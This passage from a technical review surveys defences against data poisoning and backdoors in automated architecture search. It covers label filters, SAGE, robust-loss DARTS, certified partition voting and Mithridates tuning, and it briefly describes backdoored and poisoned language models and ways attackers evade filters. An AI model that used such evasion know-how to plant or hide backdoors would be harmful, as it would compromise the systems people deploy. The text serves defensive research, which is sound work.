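| Table for operations, best reward | 54.06% |
| Table for operations, worst reward | 56.97% |
| Table for operations and connections, best reward | 42.92% |
| Table for operations and connections, worst reward | 51.47% |

All four replacement controllers did much worse than the original. Wu and Jain report no results for them on a clean list, so they may be poor at searching even without poison. Recording the best reward could also protect a bad operation, since one lucky network that contains the operation permanently raises the operation's entry.

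### Backdoors in the architecture itself

A malicious search can also return an architecture with a backdoor built into its structure. In *The Dark Side of AutoML*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2023) found such architectures without poisoning any data or altering any weights, and the backdoors survived retraining from scratch. Defences that inspect only data or weights can miss these backdoors, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that cleaning the data or resetting the weights doesn't remove them. Users therefore also need to check the architecture and where it came from.

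## Filtering poisoned data, noise-tolerant search and certified voting

Checking the code and the list of operations doesn't protect a search from poisoned data. A user who must use untrusted data can remove suspicious examples, use a search that tolerates wrong labels, or limit how much any one example can influence the result. Researchers developed filtering and influence limits for ordinary training, so nearly all the evidence for these two defenses comes from networks with a fixed architecture.

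### Finding wrong labels

Random wrong labels did more damage to DARTS than any other corruption in the 2024 experiments, so a filter that finds them could be especially useful. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, takes a labelled dataset and returns a list of examples whose labels are probably wrong. They developed it for ordinary classifiers, not for automated search. It has three steps:

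1. Split the data into parts and train a classifier on all parts but one. Use it to predict class probabilities for the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$.
3. Flag an example if the probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold.

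If the threshold for "dog" is 0.8, an image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.85 goes on the list, while one with a dog probability of 0.6 doesn't. The thresholds adjust for classes that are hard for the classifier.

A cruder filter than confident learning would remove every image whose label differs from the classifier's top prediction. Suppose 5% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are flipped, and the classifier is right about 95% of the images and spreads its mistakes evenly. By a rough calculation, the filter would remove about 2,486 of the 2,500 wrong labels. It would also remove about 2,375 correctly labelled images, nearly half of everything it discards. Confident learning's thresholds should keep many of those.

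Only 14 wrong labels would remain, or 0.03% of the data, compared with the 5% that made DARTS worse than random choice. But the discarded clean images would mostly be unusual or difficult ones, and losing them could also affect the search. In their 2024 experiments, Coalson and colleagues ran DARTS on the flipped labels without filtering them, so this benefit is only an estimate.

### Why clean-label poison is harder to find

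A label filter is unlikely to remove clean-label poison. The altered frog picture is labeled "frog", and a classifier trained on other images will usually give it the same label. To catch it, a filter has to detect something else unusual about the image.

Deep k-NN filters a labelled training set using features computed by a neural network. For each image, it finds the $k$ images with the most similar features and removes the image unless its own label is the most common among them. In a feature-collision attack, a poisoned frog image has the features of an aeroplane, so most of its neighbours are aeroplanes and the filter removes it. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poison images, they can't form a majority in any neighbourhood.

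Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against feature collision and against Zhu's attack, which surrounds the target with several poison images. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with fixed architectures and did not run an automated search.

| | Feature collision | Surrounding the target |
|---|---|---|
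| **Poison** | 16 sets of 50 images | 102 sets of 5 images |
| **Neighbours compared, $k$** | 5,000 | 50 |
| **Poison images removed** | 799 of 800 | 510 of 510 |
| **Clean images removed** | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Even 0.6% of CIFAR-10 is about 300 clean images, six times as many as a set of 50 poison images. The user doesn't know how many poison images there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class. If the class under attack is small, they first duplicate its images, because it may otherwise have too few to outvote the poison.

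The filter did much worse in 2026, when Han and colleagues compared it with newer filters. They put 500 poison images into CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18, again without an automated search. The table shows averages over 20 poisoned datasets for the smallest pixel changes, $\varepsilon = 8$.

| Filter | Feature-collision poison found | Gradient-matching poison found | All images removed under gradient matching |
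|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 34 | 19 | 205 |
| Meta-Sift | 37 | 24 | 1,000 |
| EPIC | 388 | 58 | 19,405 |
| SAGE | 490 | 482 | 844 |

Deep k-NN probably found so few because the poison stayed closer to its own class. Peri and colleagues blended the target into their feature-collision images and counted only poison that had worked against an undefended model. The feature-collision attack in the later test succeeded only 15% of the time without a defence, so many of its images may never have reached the target's neighbourhood. Gradient matching isn't designed to move poison there. With larger pixel changes, $\varepsilon = 22$, Deep k-NN found more of both kinds, but only 115 and 56 of the 500.

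EPIC, which drops examples with isolated gradients during training, did worse than chance against the gradient matching attack. It removed 19,405 images. Removing that many at random would have caught about 194 poison images, more than three times as many as EPIC caught.

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, needs a few examples that an expert has already checked. The default set has 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poison images. A network trained on CIFAR-100 compares every other image $i$ with these and estimates the probability that it is poison:

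$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if checked image $j$ is poison and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. About 43% of the images it removed in the gradient-matching test were clean.

The results are impressive, but SAGE needs two poison images already identified from the attack it is meant to filter. It was also less effective against some backdoors. It cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 13%, but that of Wicked-Blended only from 94% to 46%.

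Success rates after filtering are harder to interpret than detection counts. Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 gradient-matching images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Test accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, which is a larger drop than removing 205 images (0.4% of the data) should cause. The defended and undefended networks may have been trained differently, which could also explain part of the drop in attack success. The success rates are also averages over 20 targets, and Xu and colleagues warn that averages over random targets hide large differences between individual targets.

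### Attackers who know about the filter

If attackers expect a filter, they can design poison to pass it. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) concludes that adaptive attackers easily evade most defences that lack a mathematical guarantee. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label poison, which looks statistically normal.

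*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which poison for language models survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper reports that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker made the poison can't filter it out. The experiment didn't involve images or architecture search, so it is a reason for caution about filtering in general but doesn't measure how well filtering works in AutoML.

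Han and colleagues describe how an attacker might evade SAGE but did not run the attack. SAGE relies on undiscovered poison resembling the confirmed examples, so an attacker could make the poison images less similar to one another. This might make each image less effective, and it isn't clear whether the attacker or the defender would gain more. Poison in the checked set is another risk. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defences that rely on a supposedly clean set, all of which failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

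Filtering data before an architecture search requires a network to compute the features. The search hasn't produced one yet, but a standard pretrained network could do this. Filtering would probably help mainly in final training, since the clean-label attack on DARTS had no clear effect on the architecture. For the search itself, finding wrong labels looks more useful.

### Searching with a noise-tolerant loss

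Another approach keeps the wrong labels and changes how the search scores architectures. Chen and colleagues tested this inside an automated search. Their method takes images with noisy labels and returns an architecture, as DARTS normally does, but it replaces cross-entropy with a loss that satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), j\big) = C$$

for every image $x$ and every network $f$, where $c$ is the number of classes and $C$ is a constant. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels changes to a random wrong class, the expected loss $R$ of a network becomes

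$$R_\eta = (1-\eta)\,R + \frac{\eta}{c-1}\,(C - R) = \frac{\eta\, C}{c-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\eta\, c}{c-1}\right) R$$

The term $C - R$ appears because the losses for all the wrong labels add up to $C$ minus the loss for the right one, so the noisy loss is a linear function of the clean loss. With ten classes, 60% wrong labels shrink the difference between two networks' losses to a third, but the networks' order stays the same as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

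Chen and colleagues use robust log loss, which compares the probability of the labelled class $t$ with the probabilities of all the others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa} - \log(\kappa + p_t) + \frac{1}{c-1}\sum_{j \neq t} \log(\kappa + p_j)$$

The constant $\kappa$ keeps the loss bounded as $p_t$ approaches zero. In the earlier example with 5% wrong labels, cross-entropy ranked the cautious network above the confident one. With robust log loss and $\kappa = 0.01$, the confident network has an average loss of 0.37 and the cautious one 1.06, so the two are ranked correctly.

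The experiments put wrong labels in both the training and validation data. On CIFAR-10, the wrong label could be any other class. On CIFAR-100, it came from the same group of related classes, so "baby" could become "girl" but not "bed". All the final networks were trained on noisy labels with robust log loss, so the two DARTS columns differ only in the loss used for the search. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

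| Dataset and share of wrong labels | ResNet-18, no search | DARTS with cross-entropy | DARTS with robust log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 92.05 ± 0.40 | 94.91 ± 0.19 | 94.66 ± 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 88.95 ± 0.14 | 91.02 ± 0.78 | 90.77 ± 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 82.77 ± 0.61 | 83.31 ± 2.88 | 86.24 ± 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 61.27 ± 0.60 | 67.82 ± 0.70 | 66.47 ± 1.68 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 53.50 ± 0.94 | 52.57 ± 1.03 | 53.68 ± 1.96 |
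| CIFAR-100, 60% | 39.99 ± 2.17 | 39.22 ± 2.50 | 46.41 ± 2.65 |

The new loss helped the search only when 60% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, the gain of 7.2 points is well over twice the spread between runs. The gain of 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 is less certain. In another experiment in the paper, apparently with the same set-up, a search with cross-entropy led to 87.53%, higher than the average for either loss in the table.

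Changing the loss in final training had a larger and more consistent effect on DARTS networks. When 60% of the training labels were wrong, an architecture that DARTS had found on clean labels reached 81.01% accuracy with cross-entropy and 85.63% with robust log loss. ENAS networks gained almost nothing from the same change.

ENAS rewards architectures for validation accuracy, which already satisfies the condition on the loss, so its search should tolerate randomly flipped labels without modification. The results fit this prediction. After retraining on clean labels, the architecture from a clean ENAS search reached 95.84% accuracy, and the one from a search with 60% wrong labels reached 95.88%. However, the comparison included no random architectures, so it can't rule out that the search chose no better than chance, in which case noise would not have affected it either.

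The results provide little evidence about an attacker who can poison 5% of the data. The lowest noise level tested was 20%, where robust log loss made the search slightly worse, and nobody has tested it on the 5% label flips that disrupted DARTS in 2024. The theorem also assumes that every wrong label is equally likely. An attacker who only relabels cats as dogs violates that assumption, and the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who alters images without changing labels. The noise-injecting convolutions that Simon and colleagues added to the DARTS search space have also been tested only against wrong labels.

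Coalson and colleagues discuss potential countermeasures in their 2025 study, but the findings they summarise are about the attacks and the four searches and include no tests of a defence. Their MNIST result supports searching on a trusted dataset from elsewhere as a precaution, but the experiment measured how much a search depends on its data and did not test whether the precaution stops an attacker.

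### Voting with a guarantee

A certified defence guarantees that a prediction will stay the same as long as the attacker changes no more than a stated number of training examples, and it doesn't need to identify which examples are poisoned. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains this guarantee by training many models on separate pieces of an untrusted training set. For each test image, the method returns a class and the number of changes that the prediction can withstand.

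A fixed rule assigns each training image to one of $k$ partitions. The rule may use only the image itself, for example the sum of its pixel values, so adding one image can't move another to a different partition. One model trains on each partition, and the models vote. An inserted or removed image affects one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the prediction withstands

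$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or removals. The indicator accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number.

Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 151 votes for "frog", 60 for "aeroplane" and 39 split among the other classes. Each poisoned partition can turn a frog vote into an aeroplane vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 45 such changes, "frog" still wins by 106 to 105, but a 46th would make "aeroplane" the winner, so the guarantee stops at 45. Altering an image or flipping its label counts as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only 22 altered or relabelled images.

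The user can calculate the guarantee from data that may already contain poison. If the vote on the poisoned dataset is 151 to 60 and that dataset differs from the clean one by at most 45 changes, the clean dataset would have led to the same prediction. That prediction might still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only the attacker's influence.

More partitions allow more changes, but each model then has less data. Levine and Feizi used a fixed convolutional architecture, with no automated search, and report these results on CIFAR-10:

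| Partitions | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half the test images | Training time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None | 300 minutes |

Nine changes are far fewer than attackers make in experiments. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 means 500 altered images, or 1,000 changes. Withstanding that many would take at least 2,000 models, each trained on 25 images, and all of them would have to agree. The method did much better on the easier MNIST digits, where 1,200 models reached 95.85% accuracy and half the predictions withstood 448 changes.

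The guarantee is also stronger if the attacker can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features that a network learns from the whole dataset without using labels. With 1,000 partitions, this version reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half the predictions withstood 392 flipped labels.

Later methods improve the vote or the calculation but still take the architecture as given. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that yields larger guarantees. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also calculates how robust each model is, and finds that a few robust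 models can give a stronger guarantee than a very large number of partitions.

Levine and Feizi assume the attacker can use the full poisoning budget against each test image separately. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) instead calculates how many predictions in a group withstand the attack when the attacker has a single budget for the whole group. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives guarantees from training that limits each example's influence, and uses partition voting as a comparison.

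There may be little room to improve the voting itself. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. It would therefore be valuable to search for an architecture that learns well from 200 images.

### Why one shared search breaks the guarantee

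Suppose a user runs DARTS on the whole dataset, then trains the resulting architecture separately on each of the 250 partitions. The models no longer depend only on their own partitions:

$$f_i = \text{train}\big(P_i,\, A(D)\big)$$

$P_i$ is partition $i$, and $A(D)$ is the architecture that the search chose using the whole dataset $D$. If two operations on an edge are nearly tied, one inserted image could change the architecture of all 250 models. A vote of 151 to 60 then guarantees nothing, because one image could in principle change every vote. This would rarely happen, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

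The same problem arises with much smaller dependencies. Levine and Feizi found that the training code they had adapted used constants from the entire training set to scale pixel values, so they changed it to compute the constants separately for each partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked data and keeps the requirement that poisoning one item may affect only one partition. Tuning hyperparameters on the pooled data would also violate this requirement.

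Running a separate search inside each partition would restore the guarantee if every search used a fixed random seed and read its images in a fixed order. But with CIFAR-10 split into 250 partitions, each DARTS search would have only 100 images for the weights and 100 for $\alpha$. At the usual batch size of 64, 50 passes would give about 100 updates, compared with 19,500 in a normal search. With a learning rate of 0.0003, each architecture parameter could move only about 0.03 from its starting value of zero, so the choice of operations would be close to arbitrary.

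Running all 19,500 updates in every partition would take about as much compute as 250 full searches. Each search would also go through the same 100 images roughly 12,500 times, so it would probably overfit badly.

Training the chosen networks can take less time. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) divided each model's width by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of partitions. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But classifying the 50,000 validation images took 119 seconds instead of 15, because every model has to vote. They scaled a hand-designed ResNet-50 and did not search for an architecture.

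Keeping the untrusted data out of the search takes less computation. A user could search on a separate trusted dataset or choose an architecture by a score such as SynFlow, which uses no data. The poisoned data then can't influence the architecture, and each image can still affect only one vote. If the attacker can only flip labels, a search without labels could use all the images, for the same reason that Levine and Feizi's models could share features. These combinations follow from the theorem, but their accuracy is unknown.

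### Cheap checks on a finished search

A user who has already searched on untrusted data can repeat the search with other random seeds and compare the final accuracies. An unusually wide spread is a reason to check the labels. In the 2024 experiments, the standard deviation rose from 0.14 points on clean data to 0.46 with 5% of the labels flipped. A narrow spread does not mean that the search found good architectures, however, since those from anti-search were nearly four points less accurate than normal with a standard deviation of only 0.12.

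Comparing the chosen architecture with several random ones from the same space can reveal a search that is consistently bad. The user trains them all in the same way and scores them on trusted images. A small trusted set will reveal only serious damage. The architectures found after 5% flipping were 0.68 points worse than random ones, which is about seven images in a trusted set of 1,000. The standard error of a 97% accuracy is 0.54 points on a set that size and 0.17 points on a set of 10,000.

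Counting the convolutions in the chosen cell takes almost no compute. Only about one in 75 randomly filled DARTS normal cells would have fewer than two convolutions. The worst cell after label flipping had one, and the worst from anti-search had none. A cell with so few is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack, because differentiable search sometimes fills cells with skip connections on clean data too.

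## Searching for training settings that resist backdoors

Automated search can also help the defender. The software that tunes a learning rate for accuracy can also search for settings under which the model stays accurate but doesn't learn a backdoor from a small amount of poisoned data. Mithridates, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced in 2023, does this with standard hyperparameter-search tools. The engineer doesn't have to find the poisoned data, guess the attack or rewrite the training code.

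### Measuring resistance with a planted backdoor

To measure how easily a pipeline learns backdoors, the engineer plants one with a script. The script takes a few training examples, overwrites 5% of each with a patch of random values, and gives them all the same label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the patch replaces about 154 of them, typically a strip nearly five rows high in one colour channel.

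The engineer trains the model several times with a growing share of planted examples and each time measures backdoor accuracy, the share of patched validation images that the model gives the planted label. Backdoor accuracy rises steeply with the poisoned fraction and then levels off. The resistance point is the poisoned fraction at which the rise starts to slow. As a simpler estimate, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the fraction at which backdoor accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values. If a clean model gives the planted label to 10% of the patched images by chance and a fully poisoned one gives it to all of them, the halfway mark is a backdoor accuracy of 55%.

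If the resistance point is 0.5% in a dataset of 50,000 images, the attacker needs about 250 poisoned images to reach it. Settings that raise the point to 2% raise that number to 1,000. An attacker who can insert 600 images would get a fairly reliable backdoor under the old settings but a weaker one under the new. The weaker backdoor might still work sometimes, because the resistance point marks partial success and a backdoor can start to appear below it.

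### The search, step by step

Mithridates has four stages:

1. Search for settings that give high accuracy, as usual.
2. Measure the resistance point under those settings, planting the backdoor in between 0.001% and 1% of the training data.
3. Plant the backdoor in twice the fraction found in stage 2 and search again, this time for high accuracy on ordinary validation examples and low backdoor accuracy on patched ones.
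4. Measure the resistance point under the new settings, using separate test data.

The final model trains on the original data, without the planted examples. The fraction in stage 3 matters because almost any setting looks safe below the resistance point, while far above it only settings that ruin the model can prevent the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the search with Optuna, a tool that can handle two goals at once. It returns a Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that can't improve on one goal without getting worse on the other. For a tool that accepts only one goal, they combine the two:

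$$\max_{\lambda}\; a\,\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\lambda) - (1-a)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{backdoor}}(\lambda), \qquad a = \frac{\Delta_b}{\Delta_c + \Delta_b}$$

$\Delta_c$ is the loss of clean accuracy the engineer will accept, and $\Delta_b$ is the drop in backdoor accuracy required in return. If the engineer accepts a loss of 3 points for a drop of 100, then $a = 100/103 \approx 0.971$.

The first search trained 99 models and the second trained 360. At eight to ten minutes per CIFAR-10 model, the first search took 13 to 17 GPU-hours and the two together took 61 to 77.

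### What the extra resistance cost

The experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, for text and mainly ResNet-18 for images. The task in CelebA-Smile is to decide whether a celebrity is smiling, and the task in RTE is to decide whether one piece of text follows from another. The counts below are the published resistance points multiplied by the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Poisoned examples at the resistance point, before and after | Gain |
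|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 21 → 72 | 3.4 times |
| CelebA-Smile | 92.8% → 91.4% | 50 → 197 | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 51 → 128 | 2.5 times |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 10 → 39 | 3.9 times |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov summarise the gain as three- to fivefold, although the gain on ImageNet is smaller. The counts are less reassuring, since 16 images on CIFAR-10 is still far fewer than the 500 in a 1% budget. The ratio is also imprecise when the starting count is three, because starting from four images would make the gain fourfold and starting from two would make it eightfold.

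Stronger protection reduces accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, a ninefold gain in protection lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and a gain of just over a hundredfold lowered it by 42. Even that last model, with an accuracy of 46.9%, reached its resistance point at 312 images.

The CIFAR-10 models trained for only ten passes over the data, which helps explain why they were less accurate than Han and colleagues' ResNet-18. Longer training improves accuracy but also lets a model memorise more unusual examples, so a fully trained model might be less resistant to backdoors.

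### Does resisting an easy backdoor mean resisting harder ones?

Mithridates tests only the planted backdoor, so the protection has to carry over to attacks the engineer hasn't seen. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that it does, because the planted backdoor is unusually easy to learn. A real attacker wants a trigger that people won't notice, labels that look correct or a more complex effect. Each of these leaves the model less to learn from in each poisoned example, so the attacker needs more examples. Larger patches would be even easier to learn, but an attacker who can cover that much of an image can often fool a model without poisoning it.

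Seddik and Seddik's formulas give some support to the part about visibility, since they imply that a trigger half as strong needs at least four times as much poison.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the argument with four other backdoors on CIFAR-10, which they modified to need less poison than usual.

| Backdoor | Poisoned fraction before | Poisoned fraction after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted patch | 0.006% | 0.032% | 5.3 times |
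| Single pixel | 0.194% | 0.588% | 3.0 times |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 0.018% | 0.066% | 3.7 times |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 0.776% | 3.0 times |
| Two labels, depending on the true class | 0.053% | 0.143% | 2.7 times |

All four of the other attacks needed more poisoned data than the planted patch, both before and after the search. The search increased resistance to them less than to the patch, so quoting the patch figure would overstate the protection against them. The clean-label attack is the most worrying because it needed only 33 images under the resistant settings.

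Testing four attacks on one dataset can't establish the minimum amount of poisoned data that any backdoor would need. The 2025 paper *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* concerns attacks that need only one poisoned example. A high resistance point therefore means that the tested kinds of backdoor need more poisoned data, but it doesn't rule out another kind that needs less.

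### Which settings mattered

On CIFAR-10, the search covered nine settings, including the batch size, the learning rate, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and several simple forms of regularisation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimated how important each setting was for clean accuracy and for backdoor accuracy. The optimiser was by far the most important for clean accuracy, with a score of 0.36, but scored only 0.05 for backdoor accuracy. The highest scores for backdoor accuracy were 0.07 for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and 0.06 for label noise, which randomises some training labels. The nine scores for backdoor accuracy add up to only 0.37. If they are shares of the total variation, much of the rest probably comes from combinations of settings, which is a reason to search over all of them together.

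Adding label noise during a differentiable search could harm the search as a poisoning attack would. In the 2024 experiments, random wrong labels led DARTS to choose worse architectures. An AutoML system would avoid this by using label noise only in the final training.

Training settings that are good for one task may be bad for another. Wang, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the data for a code-summarising model in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025). A fixed trigger worked more than 30% of the time when the model trained on one example at a time, and never with larger batches. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that backdoors did not reliably take hold in a language model at a low learning rate, while a high rate ruined the model's ordinary performance. The best compromise varied between the backdoors tested.

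Resistant settings can also lower accuracy on rare classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and found that the resistant settings made the model less accurate on cats. Settings that stop a model from learning a rule from a few poisoned images can also stop it from learning from a few legitimate ones. The user could collect more examples of the rare class or make accuracy on that class another goal of the search.

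### Searching for a resistant architecture

The same two goals can guide the choice of architecture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on Fashion-MNIST with a small network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The search could change details such as the size and stride of the filters, the activation function and the amount of dropout. The resistance point rose 6.9-fold, from 0.028% to 0.192% (about 17 images to 115), and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Tuning only the training settings had raised the resistance point 3.4-fold and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

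This result is encouraging, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call it a toy example. Dropout is a form of regularisation, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the network's structure. Comparing the resistance points of the original and resistant architectures, trained with the same dropout and other settings, would separate the two effects.

Most architecture searches for robustness look for networks that withstand inputs altered at test time, rather than networks that resist backdoors. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes several such searches, but for backdoors it describes modules that people designed, such as a "honeypot" that confines the backdoor to the network's early layers. *TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for robust search by scoring untrained networks, but it also targets adversarial attacks on finished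 models. Pang and colleagues instead used architecture search to find networks with built-in backdoors.

### When the attacker can tune too

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server, which averages them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied Mithridates to CIFAR-10 split among 100 devices. The resistance point rose from four compromised devices to nine, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. They assumed the attacker could poison the data on a device but not change how the device trained.

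Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, dropped that assumption. An attacker who controls a device can raise its learning rate to make its updates larger. In a simplified case where honest and malicious gradients are equally large and point in opposite directions, attackers with 10% of the devices need a learning rate more than nine times the honest one to outweigh the honest devices. The server can respond by giving the honest devices settings that make their updates count for more.

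Lachnit and Karame searched for training settings that resist backdoors with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. They used four recent attacks and let the attacker adjust to the defender's choice. The search took about half the computation of trying all 24 configurations and gave nearly identical results. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that decays slowly, batches of 32, and ten passes over the local data per round. Most earlier studies had used two passes.

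With these settings and no other defence, the backdoor accuracy of the Chameleon attack fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. A stronger attack, A3FL, still worked on 72.8% of triggered images while it was running, even with the additional defence FoolsGold. But after the attack stopped, its backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% for only eight rounds, compared with 994 under the original settings.

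The recommended settings may not suit a single-machine AutoML system. Smaller batches and more local training help in federated learning because they strengthen the honest devices' updates. On a single machine, the same settings apply to both clean and poisoned examples, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest batches made the backdoor easier to learn.

### What the resistance point doesn't cover

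A resistance point is a percentage of the dataset, so it can mislead when the dataset grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset. Suppose an engineer measures a resistance point of 0.5% on 50,000 examples and then trains on five million. At 0.5%, an attacker would need 25,000 poisoned examples, but if the number needed stays constant, 250 are still enough. Measuring again on the full dataset would avoid the mistake.

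The planted backdoor also tests only whether a model learns a general rule from a few examples. An attacker who wants one particular image misclassified doesn't need the model to learn such a rule, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat that kind of attack as a separate problem. Random label flipping has no trigger. Stronger regularisation may help against it, as the experiments on tuning $\lambda$ suggest for other attacks on overall accuracy, but the resistance point doesn't measure whether it does.

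The data for the search may already contain poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that an existing backdoor didn't interfere with the one the engineer plants, because a model can learn several at once. If the two triggers happen to match, the model responds to the patch before the engineer has planted anything, and the software generates a new patch. These checks protect only the measurement of resistance, so measuring accuracy still requires a trusted validation set.
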